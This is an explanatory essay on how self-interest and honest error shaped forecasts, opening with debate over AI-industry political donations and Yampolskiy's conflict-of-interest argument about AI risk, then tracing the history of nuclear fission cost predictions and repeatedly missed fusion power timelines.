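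The donations show that wealthy people with stakes in AI want particular laws, but they are weaker evidence of whether those people believe in the danger. An investor could take extinction seriously and still want one federal law in place of 50 state laws, which is close to what Leading the Future wants. One of its main beneficiaries, Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, said after the election that AI "could also destroy our kids". NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI that rely largely on technology money.

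Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups both sides together. It counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors, and calls this an open effort to elect sympathetic candidates. The center campaigns for limits on election spending, so a large total suits its argument. Its description fits Andreessen's donation well, but not the $40 million that Anthropic barred from election use.

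Politicians have interests of their own. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. A candidate who warned about AI then was agreeing with most of the electorate, so that warning deserves less weight than one from 2016.

### The same argument in both directions

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, complained in 2021 that AI developers can't judge the danger impartially. He said they could lose their careers, reputations, funding and stock options, among other things. They may fear that admitting any danger would lead to expensive precautions, a moratorium or a ban. He cited Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it, and compared AI companies with oil companies that denied climate change.

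Almost every item on Yampolskiy's list also applies to people who study AI risk for a living, whose careers, reputations and grants would suffer if the danger turned out to be small. Sinclair's remark applies equally to them. He also suggests that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. A critic could answer that others accept it because it makes their own work seem vital, but neither suggestion is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

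The two conflicts of interest may differ in size. An executive with billions of dollars in shares has more to lose than a researcher on a grant. But the researcher may depend on a single funder, while many AI engineers could easily find work elsewhere. Whether a person could afford the financial loss from changing their mind is a better guide to how strong their conflict is than the total amount of money on their side of the debate.

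Yampolskiy's other arguments make it harder for any critic to be heard. He says most AI researchers are the wrong experts because they don't specialise in safety, and he defines scepticism partly as doubt about the consensus of the AI safety community. Sceptics seldom join that community, so its consensus is weak evidence against them. If a listener excluded AI developers for their conflict of interest, other AI researchers as unqualified and safety researchers as dependent on their funders, no experts would be left.

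He is more careful in places than this suggests. He calls sceptics smart and ethical, and he mainly uses "denial" for people who reject risks from existing systems. He thinks "skepticism" is a fair term for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

His best evidence is a single incident. After a paper described how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, several senior researchers contacted its authors because they were worried about its effect on the development and funding of AI research. This incident is much more informative than a list of stock options because it shows people bringing up their own interests while discussing what others should publish. An email in which a donor asked a grantee to make a forecast more frightening would be equally good evidence against people who warn about AI risk.

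## Why did nuclear electricity not become too cheap to meter?

People who distrust promises about new technology, now including AI, often quote Lewis Strauss. In September 1954 he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. That month he told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected an end to great famines and far longer lives.

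Few people quote the disclaimer Strauss gave before his predictions. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by Thomas Wellock of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, records that Strauss said a serious government body "ought not to indulge in predictions" and then made his own as an individual.

Defenders of the industry have argued that Strauss meant fusion rather than fission, which splits heavy nuclei and powers every commercial reactor. The commission's fusion programme was secret, so he could not have named it. A trade association made this case in 1980 with support from Strauss's son and former commission staff, and the chairman of another industry body repeated it in 2003.

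Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the claim that he meant fusion. The speech dealt with fission, which was in the news at the time. Holl, Anders and Buck (1985) record that President Eisenhower signed the law creating a private nuclear industry on 30 August 1954 and broke ground for the Shippingport power station on 6 September. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". A year later he called fusion a very long-range prospect. He almost certainly meant fission, though Wellock concludes that he was speaking only for himself.

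Engineers and power companies were more cautious. Makhijani quotes General Electric's research director, who said in 1951 that atomic energy was "expensive power, not cheap power as the public has been led to believe". In Physics Today's *Commercial Atomic Power* (1952), an industry spokesman expected cost to hold the technology back for some time. After Strauss's speech, the trade magazine *Electrical World* called his phrase a "delusion", and the president of a Cleveland power company called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if fuel is free, someone has to pay for the plant, the staff and the wires. Construction typically accounts for 60 to 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article by Gielecki and Hewlett for the federal Energy Information Administration.

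Strauss had an institutional reason to be hopeful, because his agency's job was to promote nuclear power. But he doesn't seem to have used the promise to win public money for power stations. In June 1956 he sharply criticised proposals in Congress for a large government-financed building programme, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*.

### Reactors at a fixed price

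By the early 1960s small subsidised reactors had shown that the technology worked, but industry and government generally expected coal and oil to stay cheaper until the 1970s. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) describes how one contract changed this expectation. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant for a New Jersey utility at $132 per kilowatt of capacity, without a subsidy. Coal plants cost between $110 and $160 per kilowatt and needed more expensive fuel, so nuclear power was cheaper at that site.

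Oyster Creek was a "turnkey" plant, which the manufacturer designed, built and took through licensing for a fixed price. Westinghouse made similar offers. Montgomery and Quirk count 13 turnkey reactors by mid-1966, when General Electric stopped offering them and Westinghouse effectively did too. Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts 14.

The manufacturers lost a lot of money. A 1974 estimate for the commission put the cost of the 13 reactors at $2.33 billion, but the utilities reported only $1.25 billion. On those figures, General Electric lost about $608 million and Westinghouse $471 million. Montgomery and Quirk call these figures educated guesses, but executives at the two companies also indicated a combined loss of around $1 billion.

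Utilities nevertheless treated the turnkey prices as evidence of what a reactor cost. They ordered seven reactors in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, most of the later ones without a price guarantee. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian called this surge in orders the "Great Bandwagon Market" in *Light Water* (1978; reviewed by Reid, 1979, in the Texas Observer). By 1968 manufacturers were taking orders for plants six times as large as any in operation.

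There were warnings about the turnkey prices. General Electric said in its 1967 annual report that commitments it had made to win customers' acceptance were still affecting its earnings. The president of the National Coal Association, who had an interest in selling coal, correctly concluded that coal was more competitive than the turnkey prices implied.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor, so the upper figure would have required finishing about one reactor a week for 28 years. Officials then lowered their expectations several times, according to figures from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the General Accounting Office (GAO).

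| Forecast | Nuclear capacity expected in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 | 825 to 1,500 gigawatts |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | 850 gigawatts (low figure) |
| Energy Research and Development Administration, 1975 | 625 gigawatts (low figure) |
| Government expectations in 1979, before the Three Mile Island accident | 340 gigawatts |

In May 1994 the country had 99 gigawatts. Utilities had ordered no reactor since 1978 and had completed none that they ordered after 1973.

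Much of the error came from overestimating demand. American electricity use grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, but by only 2.9% a year over the next two decades. At the first rate, demand would have grown more than eightfold from 1973 to 2000. At the second, it would have slightly more than doubled, reaching about a quarter of the level the earlier trend implied. Slower growth in demand explains a large part of the shortfall but not all of it, because even the low forecast from 1972 was more than eight times too high.

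Utilities reacted quickly once growth slowed. By the end of September 1974 they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They also cancelled coal plants. French planners made a similar mistake, predicting in 1973 that France would use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985, when it used 303. Global Chance, a French association of energy experts, says the state utility EDF abandoned no reactor orders, which left France with more nuclear capacity than it needed.

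The physics worked, and American reactors produced 21% of the country's electricity in 1993 and about a fifth in 2019. The fuel stayed cheap, but running a reactor took far more people than anyone had expected. Gielecki and Hewlett cite a private study which found that plants employed 150 people on average in 1977 and over 1,000 by 1990. By 1992 a nuclear plant cost about as much to run as one that burned fossil fuel. In the 1980s the congressional Office of Technology Assessment observed that some nuclear plants supplied reliable, low-cost power, yet no utility would seriously consider ordering another.

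### What reactors cost to build

The Energy Information Administration compared the estimated and final costs of 75 American plants. The table gives both in 1982 dollars per kilowatt, excluding interest.

| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at the start | Final cost | Final cost as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
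| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities learned to expect higher costs, but actual costs rose faster than their estimates. Even when plants were 90% complete, their final costs averaged about 14% above the latest estimates.

Manufacturers had expected nuclear plants to become cheaper as they gained experience, as products usually do. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that American construction costs instead more than doubled each time total nuclear capacity doubled. An average across different reactors could have hidden savings on particular designs, so the paper also examined four standard designs separately. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

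Researchers dispute whether construction costs rose everywhere. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite Arnulf Grubler's 2010 study of France as finding that costs rose even where construction was comparatively quick. For *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They found much milder increases in many countries and some periods of falling costs, and concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

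Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, argued that the original paper chose data selectively and ignored problems with the French figures. They also objected that its data included early experimental and demonstration reactors, which tend to be expensive and so can make later ones look like an improvement.

Both sides had a position to defend. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, while Koomey, Hultman and Grubler had published earlier studies showing steep cost increases. But one objection is easy to check. The 2016 study used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. Montgomery and Quirk report that interest grew from about 17% of a reactor's total cost to nearly 30% as construction took longer. At those shares, a plant with an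 unchanged overnight cost would have become about 19% more expensive.

The international data make it hard to argue that reactors must always become more expensive. But Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified costs are largely missing for China, Japan and South Korea, which build reactors relatively quickly. Even a milder increase in costs would not have made electricity too cheap to meter.

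The two most recent American projects repeated the old pattern. In 2020, reactors 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were still unfinished, and their estimated cost had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion and was likely to rise again. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two reactors at V. C. Summer in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Cooper (2017), in *A dozen reasons for the economic failure of nuclear power*, writes that the utilities had rushed to sign before the design was final because they expected dozens of other orders to push up the price. The other orders never came, and the design went through 17 formal revisions.

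### Was regulation to blame?

Supporters of nuclear power often blame regulation for its high cost. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus argues that dramatic cost escalation was an American problem, and that costs went "through the roof" when delays grew after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The accident did make costs worse, but Montgomery and Quirk had already documented large overruns in January 1978.

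They mainly blame congestion for the problems between 1966 and 1970, when manufacturers, builders and the commission's own reviewers could not keep up with the rush of orders. For the period after 1970, they mainly blame tighter safety standards and environmental reviews. In 1971 a court ruled that the commission had to consider all the environmental effects of a plant before licensing it, and by October 1972 *Electrical World* estimated that the ruling had delayed 48 plants.

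The effect of public opposition is harder to separate from that of regulation. An earlier study by Bupp concluded that opponents had used licensing hearings to raise builders' costs to what the opponents thought nuclear power cost society. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 10.5 months for utilities that applied in 1966 to 37.7 months for those that applied in 1970. But even where nobody contested the application, the average wait rose from 8.7 months to 28.3, so opponents can't have directly caused all of the delay.

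Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure why the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident, became more expensive. They attributed roughly 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections that interrupted work on site. About another 30% came from research and redesign, and most of the rest came from declining productivity that no regulation directly required. The 30% for interruptions understates the cost of safety, because the redesigns also had safety aims. The building's direct costs are only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, so the shares could be different for other parts of the plant.

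One set of interviews found that skilled workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management, such as missing tools and overcrowded work areas. At Vogtle and V. C. Summer, crews installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. Regulation can contribute to low productivity if a late rule change forces a crew to redo its work, but builders are responsible for problems like missing tools.

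The lack of standard designs probably also added to the cost. AIER (2026), a free-market institute, blames government subsidies for encouraging too many designs and too rapid an increase in size. Gielecki and Hewlett also think utilities moved to large plants before they had learned enough from small ones, and note that most American reactors were custom-built. But costs also rose for plants that shared a reactor design, so builders would also have had to standardise the rest of the plant and how they built it.

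Inflation and interest rates explain less than half of the rise in nuclear costs between 1972 and 1976. Montgomery and Quirk calculated that costs would have risen by about 60% if they had followed construction prices and interest rates, but they rose by 136%.

Devanney, in *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, attributes the rising costs to both regulation and incentives. Under a turnkey contract, which fixes the price, the manufacturer has to pay when the rules change. Once utilities took on that risk, they could pass the cost to their customers as long as nuclear power looked no more expensive than coal, so nuclear costs rose along with coal's. This explains why nobody resisted the increases very hard, but it accounts less well for the end of turnkey contracts, because manufacturers withdrew them in 1966, before most of the new rules.

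### Self-interest and honest mistakes

Bupp and Derian thought that everyone who made decisions about nuclear power had something to gain. According to Reid, they described scientists, politicians, officials and businessmen who "reinforced and amplified each other's claims". *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, from the anti-nuclear publisher WISE, quotes them describing "a circular flow of self-congratulatory claims". Their criticism is more persuasive because both men had advised nuclear programmes, Bupp in the United States and Derian in France, and both believed the world needed nuclear power.

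Much of the agreement they described was weak evidence, because people who relied on the prices of a few turnkey plants were in effect repeating the same forecast from two manufacturers.

Those prices are the clearest case of self-interest shaping what people believed, since General Electric had made commitments to win customers and its prices misled later buyers. But the company probably didn't foresee how much it would lose. According to one account cited by Montgomery and Quirk, its engineers expected a loss on Oyster Creek but thought they would break even after three such plants. Westinghouse blamed its losses partly on labour costs, which rose by 30% a year from 1967, compared with about 5% before. A company that signs a fixed-price contract has to cover any costs it underestimates, so its willingness to sign is good evidence that it at least roughly believed its forecast.

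Utilities had weaker reasons to question the cost estimates. Regulators let them earn a return on the capital they invested, so an expensive plant could increase their profits. This gave them an incentive to be careless, but it doesn't show that they deliberately lowered any estimate.

The commission's record is mixed. Its first published estimate, which it commissioned in 1968, was about $135 per kilowatt, lower than the utilities' own estimates. It assumed no inflation and an unrealistically low interest rate, and both mistakes made the reactors that the agency promoted look less expensive. But its next estimate, in 1969, was $250, higher than the utilities' figures, and its 1971 estimate was $350, when the utilities were still reporting about $300. An agency that wanted to hide the problem is unlikely to have published higher estimates than the utilities did.

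Honest error is enough to explain the demand forecasts, because power companies planned too many plants of every kind. It also explains much of the early optimism about cost. Utilities that ordered reactors in 1970 had seen very few large ones completed, and some of those had apparently come in on time and under budget. As the real costs became known, the average estimate for a new plant rose from about $200 per kilowatt in 1970 to almost $700 in 1975. Orders then collapsed, as they would if buyers had discovered that they were wrong.

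But every group of plants in the Energy Information Administration's table cost more than expected. If utilities had only been guessing badly, some groups should have cost less. Self-interest could explain this, but so could ordinary optimism, since builders of other large engineering projects also tend to underestimate costs. *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, from the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, argues that later experience with reactors justified much of the technical optimism. That is a fair defense of the engineers, but it doesn't cover Strauss's promise, which was about price.

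The United States is again planning a large expansion of nuclear power. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports that in May 2025 President Trump signed executive orders aimed at quadrupling capacity by 2050. That would be about half the lowest figure the commission once predicted for 2000. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture that autumn, the speaker said some of today's predictions of low costs come from Oklo and TerraPower, which are trying to sell reactors they have never built.

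## Why have forecasts of fusion power failed since the 1950s?

Fission reactors have supplied electricity for decades, although never at the price Lewis Strauss promised. Fusion releases energy by forcing light atomic nuclei together, as the sun does, and scientists have been trying to generate power from it since the early 1950s. *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* (Becker, 2025) quotes the plasma physicist Daniel Jassby, who said that in 75 years nobody had used fusion to produce even a tiny amount of electricity.

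Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed. The fuel therefore has to be extremely hot, which makes it a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The plasma cools if it touches a solid wall. Most projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they need the least extreme conditions. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, they produce a helium nucleus, which carries about a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest.

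### The Lawson criterion

In 1955 J. D. Lawson calculated how hot, dense and well insulated a useful fusion plasma would have to be. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, derive his result and extend it. A plasma loses energy by radiating it and by leaking heat. The neutrons fly out, but the helium nuclei can stay behind and warm the fuel. If they supply at least as much heat as the plasma loses, it burns without outside heating, which physicists call ignition. For each cubic metre of fuel, half deuterium and half tritium, this requires:

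¼n²Rε ≥ Cn²√T + 3nT/τ

The left side is the heat from the helium, where n is the number of nuclei, R measures how readily they fuse at temperature T, and ε is the energy of one helium nucleus. The first term on the right is radiation, where C is a constant. The second is leakage, which equals the plasma's heat content, 3nT, divided by the energy confinement time, τ.

Dividing every term by n² leaves only the temperature and the product of density and confinement time. The Lawson criterion requires both to be high enough. A designer can halve the density if the plasma keeps its heat twice as long. But below about 50 million °C, radiation removes more heat than the helium supplies, whatever the density.

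Physicists often multiply density, temperature and confinement time to get a score called the triple product. For deuterium and tritium, the lowest score that allows ignition is about 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, at a temperature of 14 keV, or about 160 million °C. At that temperature, a plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre would have to hold its heat for about two seconds to ignite. Roughly a sixth of the ignition score is enough for the fuel to release as much fusion energy as it absorbs.

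A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber ringed with magnets, holds a thin plasma for seconds or longer. The other main approach uses lasers to crush a fuel pellet to a much higher density, but the pellet flies apart within billionths of a second.

A high triple product can be misleading if the fuel is too cold. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of MagLIF, an American experiment whose triple product exceeded 10²¹. That would normally suggest breakeven, but the fuel reached only about 30 million °C.

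### Forecasts that depended on a budget

Some early announcements were wrong. In 1958 British researchers claimed that a machine called ZETA had achieved fusion, and the project's director, Sir John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain. They later retracted the claim (Fumento 2017, *State of the Union*). Fumento also quotes the writer Charles Seife, who thinks the dream of fusion has driven scientists to lie. That is true of a few of the cases Fumento lists, such as a fraudulent Argentine project in 1951, but nothing in his account of ZETA suggests dishonesty, and overconfidence could easily explain the mistake.

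The most detailed early forecast was *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over American fusion research from the Atomic Energy Commission. It contains five possible schedules for a demonstration reactor, which would generate electricity and prepare the way for commercial plants. The planners wrote that others would decide how much the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it.

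| Budget path | First demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at a steady level | Perhaps never | No total |
| II. Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The moderate path would have cost more than the aggressive one because it required the government to pay for laboratories and staff for seven more years.

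In 1980 Congress passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which made it a national goal to operate a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes this as a 20-year, $20 billion effort. President Carter signed the act that October, but the government never carried it out.

The date in the act was the most optimistic that Congress considered. Rowberg (2000) found in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* that congressional committees in the early 1980s also cited periods of 40 to 50 years. Quoting only the act therefore makes official expectations look more uniform than they were.

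Later panels pushed the date back. In 1990 an advisory committee recommended aiming for a demonstration plant in 2025, with the annual budget roughly doubling to $620 million by 1996. The American Institute of Physics reported that a 1995 review panel still thought 2025 was reasonable if the money was available, with commercial plants following in about 2040. Instead, Congress cut the budget from $365 million to $244 million the next year.

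### Did a lack of money make fusion late?

Dean argues that fusion fell behind because the government didn't pay for it. The budgets support this explanation, although Dean has an interest in it because he chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan and later worked for Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion.

For 1982 the government requested $460 million for fusion, or about $310 million in 1978 dollars, adjusted for consumer prices. ERDA's aggressive path called for $755 million that year, and its moderate path for $403 million. By 1990 the budget was $318 million, or about $160 million in 1978 dollars, while the two paths called for $746 million and $613 million. The programme was getting roughly as much in real terms as when ERDA's planners wrote. They had warned that research at a steady level might never produce a reactor.

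ERDA had made its 1998 date for a reactor conditional on funding that never came, so missing the date doesn't refute the plan. But the plan might have failed even with the money, because it also depended on a series of technical successes.

The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton was expected to start in mid-1981, followed by a larger machine in 1985 and an experimental power reactor in 1991. The Princeton machine started in 1982, only slightly late, but its highest scientific gain (fusion power divided by the heating power applied to the plasma) was 0.27. The European tokamak JET reached 0.64 in 1997, which was still the tokamak record when Wurzel and Hsu updated their compilation in 2025. Dean writes that these machines achieved conditions "approximating" breakeven, which is a generous description of the Princeton result because breakeven requires a gain of 1.

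It was also uncertain whether the tokamak was the right design. The planners intended to assess it in 1979 before choosing the next machine, but in 1986 the government's energy research advisers still worried that concentrating on it too early could delay a better reactor (ERAB 1986). Fumento reports that Robert Hirsch, who started the work on the 1976 plan, concluded in 2015 that tokamak power would "almost certainly be a commercial failure". Dean is more hopeful about the physics. He thinks magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if the government had built a compact tokamak proposed around 1990.

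Projects that did get their money are a better test of Dean's explanation. The American nuclear weapons programme supported the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser fusion facility in California. Its builders planned to open it in 2003 for about $1 billion, but it opened in 2009 and cost at least $4 billion. They then aimed for ignition in 2010, moved the date to 2012, and missed that too. In 2016 the Department of Energy said the question was whether, not when, the facility could reach ignition in its existing form. In December 2022 it achieved ignition as usually defined for lasers, releasing more fusion energy than the laser delivered.

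At least one critic's forecast also failed. Stephen Bodner, a retired fusion physicist, predicted in 1995 that the facility would not achieve ignition. His prediction held until 2022, when the facility achieved it.

More money would almost certainly have brought fusion closer, if only because researchers need to build new machines to learn from them. But the NIF missed its ignition target by 12 years even though it was funded, so it seems unlikely that a full budget would have kept ERDA's longer series of new machines on schedule.

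### Is fusion always thirty years away?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the old joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, they collected 45 statements published between 1986 and 2022 about when fusion would arrive, and concluded that the joke is wrong. On their fitted curve, researchers' estimate of the time remaining rose from 19.3 years three decades before the paper to 28.3 years two decades before it, then fell to 27.8 years one decade before it and 17.8 years at the time of writing.

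These numbers are less encouraging than the paper's conclusion. If the forecasts had been accurate, the wait would have shrunk by ten years every decade, but it shrank by only a year and a half in three decades. Counting forward from each date gives an expected arrival of about 2012, then about 2031, and then about 2041, where it has stayed for the last decade. The arrival date has moved later by almost as many years as have passed, although the wait hasn't always been 30 years.

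Straight lines fitted to the data similarly show the expected wait for a demonstration plant falling by about 2.5 years per decade, and the wait for a commercial plant by about 4.3. Neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.17), so the data are also compatible with no improvement. The curves fit better, but they mostly show that researchers became more pessimistic until the early 2000s and more optimistic afterwards.

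The statements are a weak basis for any of these calculations. About a dozen of the 45 only repeat the joke, but the paper counts each as a sincere forecast. One comes from a book whose author wanted to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away, but the paper records it as a 50-year forecast. The paper also treats Dean's reference to a demonstration plant in 2025 as a 20-year forecast made in 2005, although Dean was describing a target that the 1990 committee had set 35 years ahead. Some of the recent optimism also comes from companies' own targets.

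Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their review was not systematic and that many of the statements are opinions. Takeda is chief strategist of Kyoto Fusioneering, a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away*, so he benefits if people believe fusion is getting closer. But his paper includes every quotation, so readers can check the classification.

Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, draws on his 60 years in the field and recalls a different pattern. When the research was 10 years old, people told him the reactor was 10 years away; after 20 years it was 20 away, and after 30 it was 30. He is relying on memory, and his rule doesn't match the fitted curve for the 1990s, when the research was about 40 years old and the expected wait was roughly 20 years. A list of every official forecast, with its date and conditions, would be better evidence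 than either source.

### What fusion experiments have achieved

The experiments improved even though the forecasts failed. The 1995 review panel reported a 100-millionfold increase in fusion power over 20 years. JET later ran longer experiments that released 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 megajoules (about 19 kilowatt-hours of heat) in 2023. Their gains of 0.33 and 0.37 were lower than in 1997 because the researchers were trying to sustain the plasma and prepare for a larger machine rather than break the record for gain.

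The largest recent improvement was at the NIF, where gain rose from about 0.7 in August 2021 to 1.5 in December 2022. By April 2025 it had reached 4.13, and the laboratory had exceeded breakeven in eight experiments. Only one of these had been published in a peer-reviewed journal when Wurzel and Hsu wrote their update. Hsu was then working for an investment firm, Lowercarbon Capital, but most of the compilation consists of published measurements that other physicists can check.

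These gains compare the fusion energy with the laser light that hit the target. In December 2022 the laser delivered about 2 megajoules and the fuel released about 3, but EnergyNow (2023) reports that producing the laser pulse took about 300. The table shows how much the gain depends on where the input and output are measured. The first row uses Wurzel and Hsu's estimate that about 0.6% of the laser energy in this kind of experiment heats the centre of the fuel. The last row follows Lawson in assuming that a power station could turn a third of the heat into electricity.

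| What the calculation compares | Energy in | Energy out | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in the centre of the fuel with fusion energy | 0.012 MJ | 3 MJ | 250 |
| Laser light with fusion energy | 2 MJ | 3 MJ | 1.5 |
| Energy used to make the laser pulse with fusion energy | 300 MJ | 3 MJ | 0.01 |
| Energy used to make the laser pulse with possible electricity | 300 MJ | 1 MJ | 0.003 |

All four calculations describe the same experiment. A physicist would use the gain of 1.5 to judge whether the fuel burned well. The last row shows how far the facility was from running a power station, since it would have used 300 times as much energy as it could have supplied.

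Announcing the result, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm called it a step towards the president's goal of commercial fusion within a decade. Victor Gilinsky objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024 that she had left out the energy needed to make the laser beams. He accepted that this didn't matter scientifically, but thought it obviously mattered for generating power. His criticism of the politicians is fair, but the laser's designers wanted to study nuclear weapons rather than save electricity, so its low efficiency is weak evidence about whether laser fusion is possible.

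Researchers had made similar claims before. In 2013 scientists at the same laboratory reported that the fuel had released more energy than it absorbed, but the 14 kilojoules it released were less than 1% of the laser's 1.8 megajoules. In the late 1990s there were claims that the Japanese tokamak JT-60 produced five watts for every four it consumed. The machine was running on deuterium alone, and the figure was a calculation of what it would have produced if tritium had been added.

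A commercial plant would need a much higher gain. Wurzel and Hsu think practical power probably requires a scientific gain of at least 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers. A laser plant would also have to fire about once a second for months. Tammy Ma, one of the facility's leading scientists, told Becker that the facility doesn't get ignition every time and that "the science of fusion is not solved".

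Most designs also need a blanket around the plasma to absorb neutrons, turn their energy into heat and produce new tritium. When Becker wrote, nobody had built a full-scale blanket, and no facility existed to test how well materials withstand years of neutron damage. A forecast based only on the Lawson criterion therefore leaves out much of the remaining work.

### ITER and the private companies

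ITER, an international tokamak in southern France, should produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power its plasma receives. The partners started the project in 2006 and planned to finish in 2016 for $6 billion. By 2024 the estimated cost was about $22 billion. In May 2025 Becker reported that the partners didn't expect to finish until around 2034, partly because of faulty equipment. ITER won't generate electricity, and a power station based on its results could not operate before the 2050s.

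Private companies have promised much earlier dates.

| Company | Promise | Position at the time of the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | In 2014, a prototype within five years and a working device within another five | Little progress beyond an early experiment by 2017 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | A tokamak called SPARC producing more energy than it takes in by 2025 | In May 2025, the company expected to complete SPARC in 2026 |
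| Helion | In 2021, net electricity by 2024 | Missed |
| Helion | In 2023, power for Microsoft by 2028 | In May 2025, the company said it was on schedule |

Commonwealth has the more conventional design, a tokamak called SPARC that is much smaller than ITER because its magnets are stronger. The company's chief science officer, Brandon Sorbom, says no law of physics prevents commercial fusion within ten years. That may be true, but it leaves out the time needed to learn to run a new machine. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, says fusion experiments have usually taken 10 to 15 years to approach their best performance. None of the companies Becker examined had allowed for this in its schedule. SPARC will also run for only about 30 seconds at a time, because its magnets would otherwise overheat.

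Helion is harder to assess because it has published few details. It plans to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma, without a blanket. No expert Becker asked would say how plausible this was.

Sam Altman was Helion's chairman at the time of Becker's report and had invested more than $375 million in it. In 2022 he predicted that by 2024 the company would know everything it needed to design a fusion generator for mass production. In January 2025 he said that fusion would work within a few years. His investment is a clear conflict of interest, but it is also a sign that he believes what he says, because he would lose a great deal of money if Helion failed. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Coefficient Giving, has also invested in Helion.

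### Why researchers and companies promise early dates

People raising money have a reason to promise results before their funders lose patience. Tony Donné, who managed Eurofusion, the consortium that ran experiments at JET, told *Nature* that private companies promise a working reactor in ten years "just to attract funders". Woit (2022) quotes him in *This and Next Year’s Hype* and adds that if a company has to say "ten years" or close to it, the sensible choice is to say so and deal with the failure later. Donné had an interest too, since his publicly funded programme competes with the companies for attention, but Helion's missed deadline is consistent with his complaint.

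Melanie Windridge, a director of the Fusion Industry Association and a consultant to the fusion company Tokamak Energy, defended the companies in the same article. She thinks that bold targets are necessary and that people should regard them as aspirations, not promises. Engineers often work faster towards an ambitious deadline, but an investor or a minister who reads "2030" may not realise that the company doesn't expect to meet it.

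Funders and the people they fund can also draw confidence from each other. Former Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said he was encouraged by the $5 billion that private investors had put into fusion, because somebody must think it had a good chance. Gilinsky pointed out that those investors were surely relying on the enthusiasm of fusion physicists. Bupp and Derian had described similar circular confidence among promoters of fission.

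Politicians have also encouraged early dates. When considering the 1972 budget, a House committee complained that fusion research was moving too slowly and wanted to proceed "without further delay". In the mid-1970s Congress began to give the programme more money than it requested. ERDA therefore included dates in its plan partly because its funders wanted them.

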